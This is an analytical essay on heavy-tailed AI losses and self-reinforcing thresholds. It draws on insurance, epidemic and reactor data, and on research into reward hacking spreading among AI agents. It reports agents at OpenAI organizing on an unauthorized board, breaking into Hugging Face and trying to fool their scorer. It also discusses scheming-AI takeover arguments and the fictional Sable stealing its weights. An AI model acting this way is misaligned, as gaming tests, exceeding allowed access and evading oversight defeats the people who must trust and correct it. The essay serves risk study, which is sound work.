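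One argument is that a capable, scheming AI would wait, because an early attempt to take over would expose it. Developers would then learn to fix only the failures they could see. Another concern is that driving measured failure rates towards zero looks like progress even if the underlying problem remains. And if a monitor fails when an AI has a real opportunity to take over, nobody can repeat the test with a better one.

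Yudkowsky adds that gradual change does not guarantee time to learn. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, on the lessons of the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the French had expected to have at least three days to respond. The invasion was continuous, but France fell before it could rebuild its defences.

The researcher replies that a model would have to care about little except taking over, and identify closely enough with its successors to leave the job to them. That seems a lot to assume about systems that nobody can predict. The break-ins of 2026 also fit the researcher's view, since the failures were visible and fell far short of catastrophe. But one critic in the discussion had said that developers should build stronger models only if existing ones almost never fail safety tests on tasks within their abilities. The same break-ins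 show that developers have had chances to learn but have not yet learned enough to meet that condition.

### The assumptions behind the forecast

Present models are opaque and easy to copy, and there is little data on their accidents. The forecast that everyone will die needs further assumptions. Kraus groups the doubts about those assumptions into three questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

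On the difficulty of alignment, Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI has some advantages over a reactor. Developers who knew what they were doing could choose how an AI thinks, while nobody can choose the laws of physics, and AI itself could help with the research. They give these advantages little weight because they think developers lack that understanding and an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. They also claim that people cannot tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus calls this claim bold, and finds it hard to rule out a system that is capable enough to offer useful ideas and safe enough to work with.

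*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, another critical reply, takes the book's core claim to be that developers train AI where it cannot cause a disaster, but nobody can predict what it will do once it is far more powerful. That unpredictability is a good reason for alarm but a poor basis for near-certainty about the outcome, because someone who cannot predict what a system will do cannot be sure that it will kill everyone.

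The book addresses whether a misaligned AI would win by telling the story of Sable, an AI that steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Kraus reads the story as a list of obstacles to a takeover that people could strengthen, for example with better security at AI companies and biological laboratories. Kraus also questions the book's sharp break between Before and After. Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming that machine intelligence will leap ahead at some threshold, as human intelligence did after our ancestors' brains grew several times larger than a chimpanzee's. If progress is smoother, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

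There is now some evidence about what happens before superintelligence. In the book's story, an AI called Sable is capable of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of its cyberattacks. Kraus found this implausible in December 2025. Kraus's doubts about the testing look justified, because within a year OpenAI had shelved a model that failed its safety tests. But the book was more realistic about the cyberattacks than it seemed, since OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

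## Are losses from AI heavy-tailed?

The break-ins of 2026 did fairly little damage, but we can infer almost nothing from a few small incidents about how large later ones could be. There are too few recorded losses from AI to estimate a tail exponent directly. The evidence comes from rough counts of AI incidents, from measured losses in cybersecurity and epidemics, where AI could do great harm, and from experiments on whether AI makes such harm more likely.

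### Fewer incidents per use, but larger ones

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, has the broadest count of AI incidents. Its lead author works for a company in that business. The report compares the growth of an index of AI incidents with that of an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages press reports of AI failures, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of users and messages, the amount of text that models process, and what businesses spend on access to models.

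Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%. By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. This ratio also fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two data series.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this figure. Three yearly data points cannot establish a trend, and some of the series have no data for 2023. The incident index mixes real harm with attempts that companies blocked and unproven allegations. Journalists may stop reporting failures that have become routine, and businesses have good reasons to keep quiet about their own. The one comparison that uses a single company's data also shows less improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports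 per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may explain part of the growth in moderation. AI has probably become safer per use, but the 80% figure is too rough to treat as a measurement of the improvement.

The ratio also doesn't measure the size of losses, and the largest seem to be growing. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, alleging that it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements by Google's AI search feature. AI companies also face a growing number of wrongful-death suits, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

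These are claims in lawsuits, taken from news coverage rather than a complete record. The largest loss also tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the distribution stays the same. With a Pareto exponent of 1.2, 3.8 times as many incidents makes the largest loss about three times as large. The rise from an air fare to tens of millions of dollars is far greater than that, which suggests that people now trust AI with more important things. But the rise alone doesn't show that the tail has become heavier, and Trout and colleagues claim only that it could become heavy if nobody works to control the extremes.

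Incidents can become rarer per use while the expected loss per use rises. Suppose a million uses of an AI product in 2023 lead to 1,000 incidents that cost $1,000 each, or $1 per use. If the product follows the two indices, by 2025 it has 19.3 million uses and about 3,800 incidents. If each incident still costs $1,000, the loss per use drops to 20 cents. If one of the 3,800 costs $50 million, the loss per use is nearly $2.80. The incident rate falls by 80% in both cases because it counts every incident equally, whether the loss is $1,000 or $50 million.

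A roughly fivefold rise in the average loss per incident would cancel out the benefit of the fall in the incident rate. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, a fall in the exponent from 1.5 to 1.07 would cause such a rise. The median loss would rise by only a fifth, so the technology would still seem to most users to be getting safer.

### When a few incidents belong to a different distribution

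Where AI has no loss record of its own, an analyst can borrow one from a similar activity. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls these borrowed records lookalike distributions. One example is an AI-driven robot that picks goods in a warehouse. The analyst starts with the known delays from ordinary warehouse machines, then adds a small probability, ε, that a failure comes from a separate, heavy-tailed distribution:

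P(loss > x) = (1 − ε)·P(ordinary loss > x) + ε·P(extreme loss > x)

In a model like this, AI can reduce the usual delay and still make a disaster more likely. The analyst has to choose ε by judgment until real data arrive, so the model cannot settle whether losses from AI are heavy-tailed. It does show that a small share of heavy-tailed incidents can account for most of the very large losses. Suppose 999 incidents in 1,000 come from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, and the remaining one comes from a Pareto distribution with the same smallest loss but an exponent of 0.8. Most losses more than about 23 times the smallest then come from the second distribution.

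A long list of everyday AI failures would therefore be weak evidence about the tail, which depends on the few failures that could cause enormous losses. Cyberattacks and epidemics could cause such losses, and researchers have measured the tails of both.

### What cyber insurance claims show

Insurers call a catastrophe a "cat". *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses "cyber kitten" for a smaller event of the same kind, one that hits at least two organizations but costs less than the $1 billion total at which it would count as a cat. Cats are too rare to estimate the shape of the tail from them alone, so the researchers asked whether kittens and cats could come from a single distribution.

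One study used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and losses that shared a cause. It identified more than 150 small catastrophes and four large ones: the theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, the attacks on the payment company Change Healthcare and the car-dealer software firm CDK Global, and the CrowdStrike outage. A manual check of 600 claims found four labelling errors.

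Insurance claims don't show the full cost of an event, because insurers pay nothing below the deductible or above the policy limit. So the team measured size by the number of organizations that filed claims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year's data. This measure tracks cost roughly. All four catastrophes were among the ten events with the most victims, but CrowdStrike, the costliest, ranked third and CDK Global seventh.

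The study finds that each tenfold increase in size makes an event five to seven times less likely. To turn this into a tail exponent, we need to know whether it refers to events of *about* a given size or of *at least* that size. The exponent in the paper, 1.74, belongs to the probability density, which describes events of about a given size. The exponent of the exceedance curve is always one lower, which makes it 0.74 here. Since 10^0.74 is 5.5, the five- to sevenfold fall does refer to exceedance, and it corresponds to tail exponents between 0.70 and 0.85. (One equation in the paper prints the power as −1.74, but its answer of 0.183 is correct only for −0.74.)

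Because this exponent is below 1, the expected loss would be infinite without a limit on the size of an event. Henderson and colleagues expect an event at least as large as MOVEit about every four years, and for their worst-case estimate they put its cost at $2 billion. On those figures, such events would cost an average of about $5 billion a year if no event could exceed $200 billion, and about $10 billion if the limit were $2 trillion.

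The team's own conclusion is reassuring. They expect an event 100 times as large as MOVEit, costing $100 billion to $250 billion, about once every 206 years. Five natural disasters in the past 20 years have each cost more than $100 billion, and the insurance market survived them. They also consider their estimate pessimistic because people act to limit the damage as an attack spreads. In 2017, for example, companies that the NotPetya attack had not yet reached switched off their computers.

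The 206-year estimate is very uncertain. It is an average over 10,000 resamplings of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years, so a few very long estimates have probably pulled it up. If a MOVEit-sized event happens every 4.2 years on average and events become 5.5 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, the estimate for the larger event is about 127 years instead. The chance of the larger event within 50 years is 22% using the 206-year estimate and about a third using the 127-year estimate.

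The model also fits the historical record imperfectly. It predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about once every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, such an event would cost $10 billion, and a separate list of past catastrophes contains nine events of that size between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues point out that most of the losses on that list came before 2005, and that they may have understated the cost of the recent events used for comparison. Both points are reasonable, but they don't settle whether the quiet years since 2005 or the bad years before are the better guide to future losses.

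Victim counts could also overstate or understate how heavy-tailed the financial losses are. Suppose the cost of an event grows in proportion to the number of victims raised to a power b. The tail exponent for financial losses is then 0.74 divided by b. If b is 0.7, because the cost per victim falls as events grow, the exponent is about 1.06 and the expected loss is finite. If b is 1.2, because victims of a huge event struggle to find help, the exponent is about 0.62 and the expected loss is infinite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per stolen record falls as data breaches get larger, which favours a value of b below 1 for breaches.

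A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, fits the data slightly better than the power law, but not significantly. Under a lognormal, very large losses eventually become rare faster than under a power law, and the mean is always finite. The claims data are therefore good evidence that a few events dominate cyber losses, but much weaker evidence that the exponent is below 1. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents could break into companies on their own, so the damage they record came from human attackers and faulty software.

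### One defect, many victims

In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The affected customers had little in common except that they used CrowdStrike's security software.

Even the cost of this well-documented event is in dispute. Henderson and colleagues use an estimate of $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues put losses in the United States alone at tens of billions. If the higher figure is right, the costliest event in Henderson and colleagues' cyber study cost at least ten times their estimate.

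AI agents share suppliers in the same way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited by Trout and colleagues. In 2025 a single update changed the behaviour of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that a vast number of people were using. The update made the model so eager to agree with people that it could reinforce their delusions, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later.

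Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of a faulty AI agent. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, a year with more than $30 million in losses comes less than once in ten million years. Now suppose three providers each serve 270 of the companies, and half of each customer's risk comes from a defect that would hit all of that provider's customers at once. The expected total is still $10 million, but a year with at least $270 million in losses comes about once every 67 years.

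Correlation of this kind concentrates expected loss in rare, large events without increasing it. But at the chlorine works, a common cause greatly increased expected deaths, because nobody died unless several safeguards failed together. AI failures would be more like those at the chlorine works when the victims normally depend on one another for help. If one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can take patients to another, but if every hospital in a city loses them, patients may have nowhere to go.

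Trout and colleagues mention several things that limit the danger: each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, most developers of AI products keep a backup from another provider ready, and companies fix flaws quickly. A backup works best against an outage, which everyone notices. It is less useful against a model that keeps running but gives bad answers, because somebody has to spot the problem before switching. It also wouldn't help if all the providers' models shared a weakness, for example if a single prompt could bypass everyone's safeguards. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind, but none has yet caused a major loss.

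Losses from a shared defect also differ from a Pareto tail, because the number of customers limits the number of direct victims. Such defects occasionally cause a very large loss of fairly predictable size, which insurers can try to exclude or cap. Failures that spread from one system to the next have no such natural limit.

### Epidemics already have a heavy tail

With epidemics, AI does not need to change the tail to do great harm. It only needs to make a dangerous outbreak more frequent.

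Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median was 76,000 deaths, but the average was 4.9 million because a few epidemics killed far more people than the rest. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62, which again implies an infinite average, although the real average must be finite because no disease can kill more people than are alive.

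Because a death toll cannot exceed the world's population, Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale of deaths so that the world's population corresponded to infinity. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the stretched data and then converted the results back to real deaths. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, this gave an expected toll of 20.1 million, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the historical record. The historical average is lower because the record probably does not yet contain the worst epidemic that could happen.

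The range within two standard errors of their estimated exponent is about 0.4 to 1.7, so the true exponent could be above 1. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a lognormal distribution fits the same data equally well. He also found that the estimated exponent kept rising as he restricted the data to larger epidemics, whereas a true Pareto tail would give a stable value. The exponent rose in the same way when he simulated lognormal data.

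Corral's distribution is less extreme in theory, but its average is still high. With his fitted values, and with deaths limited to the world's population, the average epidemic in the data's range would kill about 14 million people, nearly three times the historical average. The disagreement matters for the very worst cases, but in both accounts rare epidemics cause most of the deaths.

The table compares the two exponents with the one for nuclear accident costs since 1980.

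| Losses | Tail exponent | A loss ten times as large is rarer by a factor of | Each tenfold range adds, compared with the one before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber events, by victims | 0.74 | 5.5 | 1.8 times as much |
| Epidemics, by deaths | 0.62 | 4.1 | 2.4 times as much |
| Nuclear events, by cost | 0.55 | 3.5 | 2.8 times as much |

All three estimates are below 1, though there are serious doubts about each. Their similarity does not prove that AI losses would follow the same pattern. But an AI that helped cause cyberattacks or epidemics would add to losses that are already heavy-tailed.

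### How much AI might raise the frequency

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

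Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's model o3 and found that it had reached that level by April 2025.

The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. They put the annual risk there at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and companies that sell synthetic genetic material screened customers and orders. On these forecasts, the safeguards could remove most of the added risk even if AI were this capable.

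If the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.3% to 1.5% and the epidemics are no worse, expected deaths rise fivefold. The heavy tail makes that increase much larger in absolute terms. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 a year to 1,500. If the average were 20 million, as in Cirillo and Taleb's tail, they would rise from 60,000 a year to 300,000. The second calculation assumes that human-caused epidemics would be as deadly as the large natural ones of the past, and nobody knows whether they would be.

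These forecasts are informed opinions about an event with no good record. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested one of the assumptions behind them, that AI gives beginners practical laboratory skills. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Nobody taught them how, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

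Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI were somewhat more successful at growing cells (69% compared with 55%) and tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

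So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect from those models. It also weakens the case for inferring danger from test scores, because participants could use o3, the model that had matched the virologists. Many participants found YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

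The results surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish. After the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a later trial found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in novices' success rate only about doubled the estimated risk. That is plausible, since most people who could make a dangerous virus would never want to, and the trial left out obstacles such as obtaining the materials.

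The trial's results may also be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND of the participants' questions to the models. The models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong answers as well as poor lab technique held the participants back, newer models could help beginners more.

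Newer evidence is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it on biology tasks done at a computer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either the company's new model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. But the small sample and one participant's extreme outlier result make the trial weak evidence for ruling out an effect, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

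Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. The biosecurity review suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Even a much larger trial of beginners would not measure how much AI could help people with scientific training.

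## Do AI harms have thresholds past which they run away?

If epidemics become more frequent but no deadlier, expected deaths rise only in proportion to their frequency. Harm can rise much faster when one harmful event sets off others. Close to a critical threshold, a change of a few per cent can turn short chains of events into very long ones. This is the strongest argument that a small change in AI could have enormous consequences, but it applies only to harms that set off further harms and are already near the threshold.

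### The margin in a nuclear reactor

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split and release two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, stays steady if k is exactly 1, and grows in power if k is above 1. A working reactor normally runs with k at 1.

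How fast the reaction grows depends on when the neutrons appear. Most emerge immediately, and in a typical water-cooled reactor they cause the next split within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons behaved like this, a k of 1.001 would multiply the power about 22,000 times in one second, and no operator or control rod could respond in time. But fragments of the split nuclei release about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 around 13 seconds later, on average. While k stays below roughly 1.0065, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so the delay slows its growth. At a k of 1.001, the power then takes about 40 seconds to double.

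When k is above 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth alone. Raising k from 1 to 1.001 makes the power rise slowly enough for operators to correct it, but the same increase from 1.0065 to 1.0075 multiplies the power more than ten thousand times in a second if nothing intervenes. Yudkowsky and Soares fear this kind of runaway from AI.

In most reactors, k also falls as the fuel heats up, which slows the reaction. The Chernobyl design was dangerous partly because boiling in the core could raise k. A reactor's safety therefore depends on how fast the feedback works and what opposes it, as well as on how far k is from the threshold.

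### How long a chain of events becomes

The same arithmetic applies to any event that can trigger others, such as an infection or a computer worm. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further events that one event triggers. The first event leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first event, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

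Mathematicians call this a branching process. The table assumes that events trigger one another independently at random.

| R | Expected events in a chain | Expected events if R rises by 0.005 | Median chain | Chains of more than 100 events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.02 | 1 | practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.5 | 2 | about 1 in 60 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 2 | about 1 in 14 |

Raising R by 0.005 barely changes the expected total when R is 0.5, but doubles it when R is 0.99. The median barely changes, just as when a Pareto tail gets heavier. When R reaches 1, the chance that a chain exceeds a given size falls only as the inverse square root of that size. This tail has an exponent of 0.5, which makes it slightly heavier than the one estimated for the cost of nuclear accidents.

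When R is above 1, the expected total has no limit, and a chain can grow until it runs out of things to affect or somebody stops it. Many chains still die out by chance. At an R of 1.1, about 82% of chains that start from a single event die out, and five in a row would do so 38% of the time. A few incidents that died out are therefore poor evidence that R is below 1.

### Random variation near the threshold

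In practice R would vary from week to week, as people changed how they used a system or attackers tried new methods. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a system whose distance from a threshold varies at random. The model makes four main assumptions:

- A single quantity, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, controls the system.
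- Below the threshold, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss.
- Above it, the system jumps to a harmful state, and the size of the jump follows a power law in the distance from the threshold.
- Random variation can carry the controlling quantity past the threshold, and a larger jump causes a larger loss.

Perrier concludes that the chance of a very large loss is then essentially the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the losses have a Pareto-like tail. If so, a developer could limit the risk of disaster by keeping the controlling quantity well away from the threshold.

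Whether random variation near a threshold produces heavy-tailed damage depends on the power law that relates the size of the jump to the distance from the threshold. The proof assumes that the jump grows without limit as the system approaches the threshold from above. In that case even mild, bell-shaped variation produces a heavy tail, because the system sometimes lands extremely close to the threshold. But in the paper's worked example, the jump starts from zero and grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. Large losses then require the controlling quantity to go far beyond the threshold, and the tail is heavy only if that quantity has a heavy tail.

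A branching process has the property the proof needs, because the expected size of a chain, 1/(1 − R), grows without limit as R approaches 1 from below. Suppose R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1 in a given week. The expected size then exceeds 100 events in 5% of weeks and 1,000 events in 0.5% of weeks. Because a tenfold increase in size is only ten times less likely, the tail exponent is 1 and the average across weeks is infinite. If R instead varies between 0.3 and 0.5, an equally wide range, the expected size never exceeds two events.

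Perrier's model contains no data on AI, and Perrier says it is open to debate which quantity would be the controlling one in a real AI system. To apply any of these models, researchers first have to find a self-reinforcing harm from AI.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly read and build on one another's work, so one agent's bad behaviour can spread to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified. Honest agents failed the test or reported the problem, while agents that cheated wrote code to give the wrong answer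 the test expected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When the shared team record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

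Some of this cheating was probably not contagion. In the first round 11% of agents cheated, far more than the planted cheater's six neighbours could account for. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Agents who face the same faulty test can each start cheating because of it without copying anyone, which is called correlated failure. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

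Vaid's experiments show that agents copy cheating, but they do not give a reproduction number. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, estimated one. They trained an agent to cheat automated tests and made it the start of a chain. At each step, a new agent saw five pieces of code that had passed the tests and then wrote its own, and only code that passed went on to the next agent. When cheats are still rare, their share of the passing code is multiplied at each step by

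R = 5 × (chance that an agent cheats after seeing one cheat among the five) / (chance that it passes without cheating when it has seen no cheats)

An agent's chance of passing honestly affects whether cheating spreads, because honest solutions dilute the cheats. Suppose an agent that sees one cheat copies it 10% of the time. If it can pass 80% of its tasks honestly, R is about 0.6 and cheating fades. If the tasks are harder and it can pass only 40% honestly, R is 1.25 and cheating spreads, even though the agent is no more willing to cheat.

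Hu and colleagues estimated an R of 3.4, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 6.3, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks when the cheating code came with comments that justified it. Without such comments, R was below 1. It was also below 1 for the same model on the full range of tasks, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both hard and ordinary tasks. Cheating grew along the chains where R was estimated at 3.4 and faded along the others.

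The team then tried to push a growing chain below the threshold by adding honest solutions to the pool. They predicted from their measurements that growth would stop once these made up about 53% of the candidates. In the experiment, cheating grew with no additions, persisted at 36%, and faded at 53% and 69%. This is the best evidence here that AI systems can have a threshold and that researchers can predict where it lies. However, the chain was artificial and its grader was deliberately weak. Hu and colleagues also note that cheating can still grow with R below 1 if it is already common.

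Groups of AI agents can also have a threshold past which a temporary influence changes their opinion permanently. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that chose between two opinions after seeing the others' choices. The agents tended to follow the majority but also had leanings of their own. The team then temporarily added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion. On one question about gender, 35 stubborn agents shifted the group's opinion, and it stayed shifted after they left. On a question about renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 had no lasting effect, because the agents' own preference was strong enough to bring the group back. Whether a disturbance has a permanent effect can therefore depend on how close the group is to a tipping point.

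### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI drew one another into a real attack. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

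OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. One agent set up an unauthorized message board, and more than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

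The agents organized themselves to a surprising degree. Dozens or hundreds of them worked together on projects, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

The agents were mainly trying to find a general way to fool the program that scored the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mostly for clues about how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. METR found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would be useful to the others, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

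When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. The attack slowed on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at the same time for reasons METR could not establish. The agents had also found little that helped them fool the scorer. Their access to Hugging Face ended the next day.

We can't estimate a reproduction number from the growth from one agent to more than 50 in a few hours, though growth that fast looks like a number far above 1. Many agents found the board by themselves, because they had similar impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat in the same shared system. OpenAI also launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, which would have increased the numbers even if no agent had influenced another. The rapid shift of agents already on the board towards a single target is better evidence of spread, although they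 were all responding to the same discovery.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model for incidents like this one. In the model's simplest form, R is the number of other agents that a misbehaving agent reaches before something stops it, multiplied by the chance that each adopts the behaviour. If it reaches four agents and each has a 20% chance of adopting the behaviour, R is 0.8 and the expected chain is five agents. Raising the chance to 24% raises R to 0.96 and the expected chain to 25 agents.

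Wu and colleagues tested adoption in 20 simulated workplaces. Four AI systems rarely took a prohibited action when they had ordinary tasks (0–5% of cases), but often did when they inherited a harmful task that was already under way (40–95%). The team created the harmful tasks deliberately, and did not measure how many others a misbehaving agent would reach in a working system or how quickly that agent would recover, so they do not claim to know R for any real group of agents.

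### AI research that speeds itself up

A much larger feedback loop could arise if AI improved AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The danger would come largely from speed, because capabilities could grow faster than safety research and society's ability to respond.

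A loop of this kind also has a threshold, because progress usually gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research that compares the extra research productivity from each improvement with the growing difficulty of the next one. Above the threshold, the extra productivity more than offsets the added difficulty. On this account, the intelligence an AI needs to cross the threshold depends on how many easy discoveries its field has left. A brilliant AI might not cross it in a nearly exhausted field, even though a fairly modest one could where many easy discoveries remain.

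Suppose AI does all the research, its research speed doubles with each doubling of its capability, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the one before, progress stays at one doubling a year. If each needs only 1.8 times as much work, it takes 90% as long as the last, and ten doublings take 6.5 years instead of ten. If each needs 2.2 times as much, ten doublings take about 16 years.

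Crossing this threshold would therefore feel much less sudden than crossing the one in a reactor. Just past it, progress would speed up a little with each step, and people would have years to notice. But if each doubling took 1.8 times as much work as the last, the doublings would keep getting shorter, and on paper an unlimited number would fit into ten years. They would fit into two years if each doubling took the same amount of work.

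The latest work does not settle which side of the threshold AI research is on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines whether progress could accelerate without more computing power or human researchers. In its model, better AI can speed up AI research by taking on a larger share of the tasks and by doing more research with the same computing power. According to the paper, some version of this feedback loop already operates, since AI companies report that AI is speeding up their research. But the paper also notes that there is no agreed measure of how much AI research is automated, and that it is unclear what data would be needed to measure the loop.

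The same paper cites METR's finding that the length of tasks that frontier models can complete has doubled every four to seven months. It is unclear from this rate how much of the progress comes from feedback. Companies were also spending more on chips and researchers, and growing investment can produce rapid doubling even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

### What could keep R below 1

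Sceptics think real systems contain too many obstacles for any of these loops to run away. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that diminishing returns or other basic constraints will prevent an intelligence explosion.

Bottlenecks are one such constraint. Suppose AI could do 90% of research work instantly, but the other 10% still took people or experiments as long as before. Research could then go at most ten times as fast, however capable the AI became. This argument is strong while people still do a substantial part of the work, but it weakens quickly as automation nears completion. The limit is 1 divided by the share of work that remains, so it rises to 100 times when only 1% is left. Much therefore depends on whether the last few tasks, such as running large experiments on scarce chips, are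 hard to automate.

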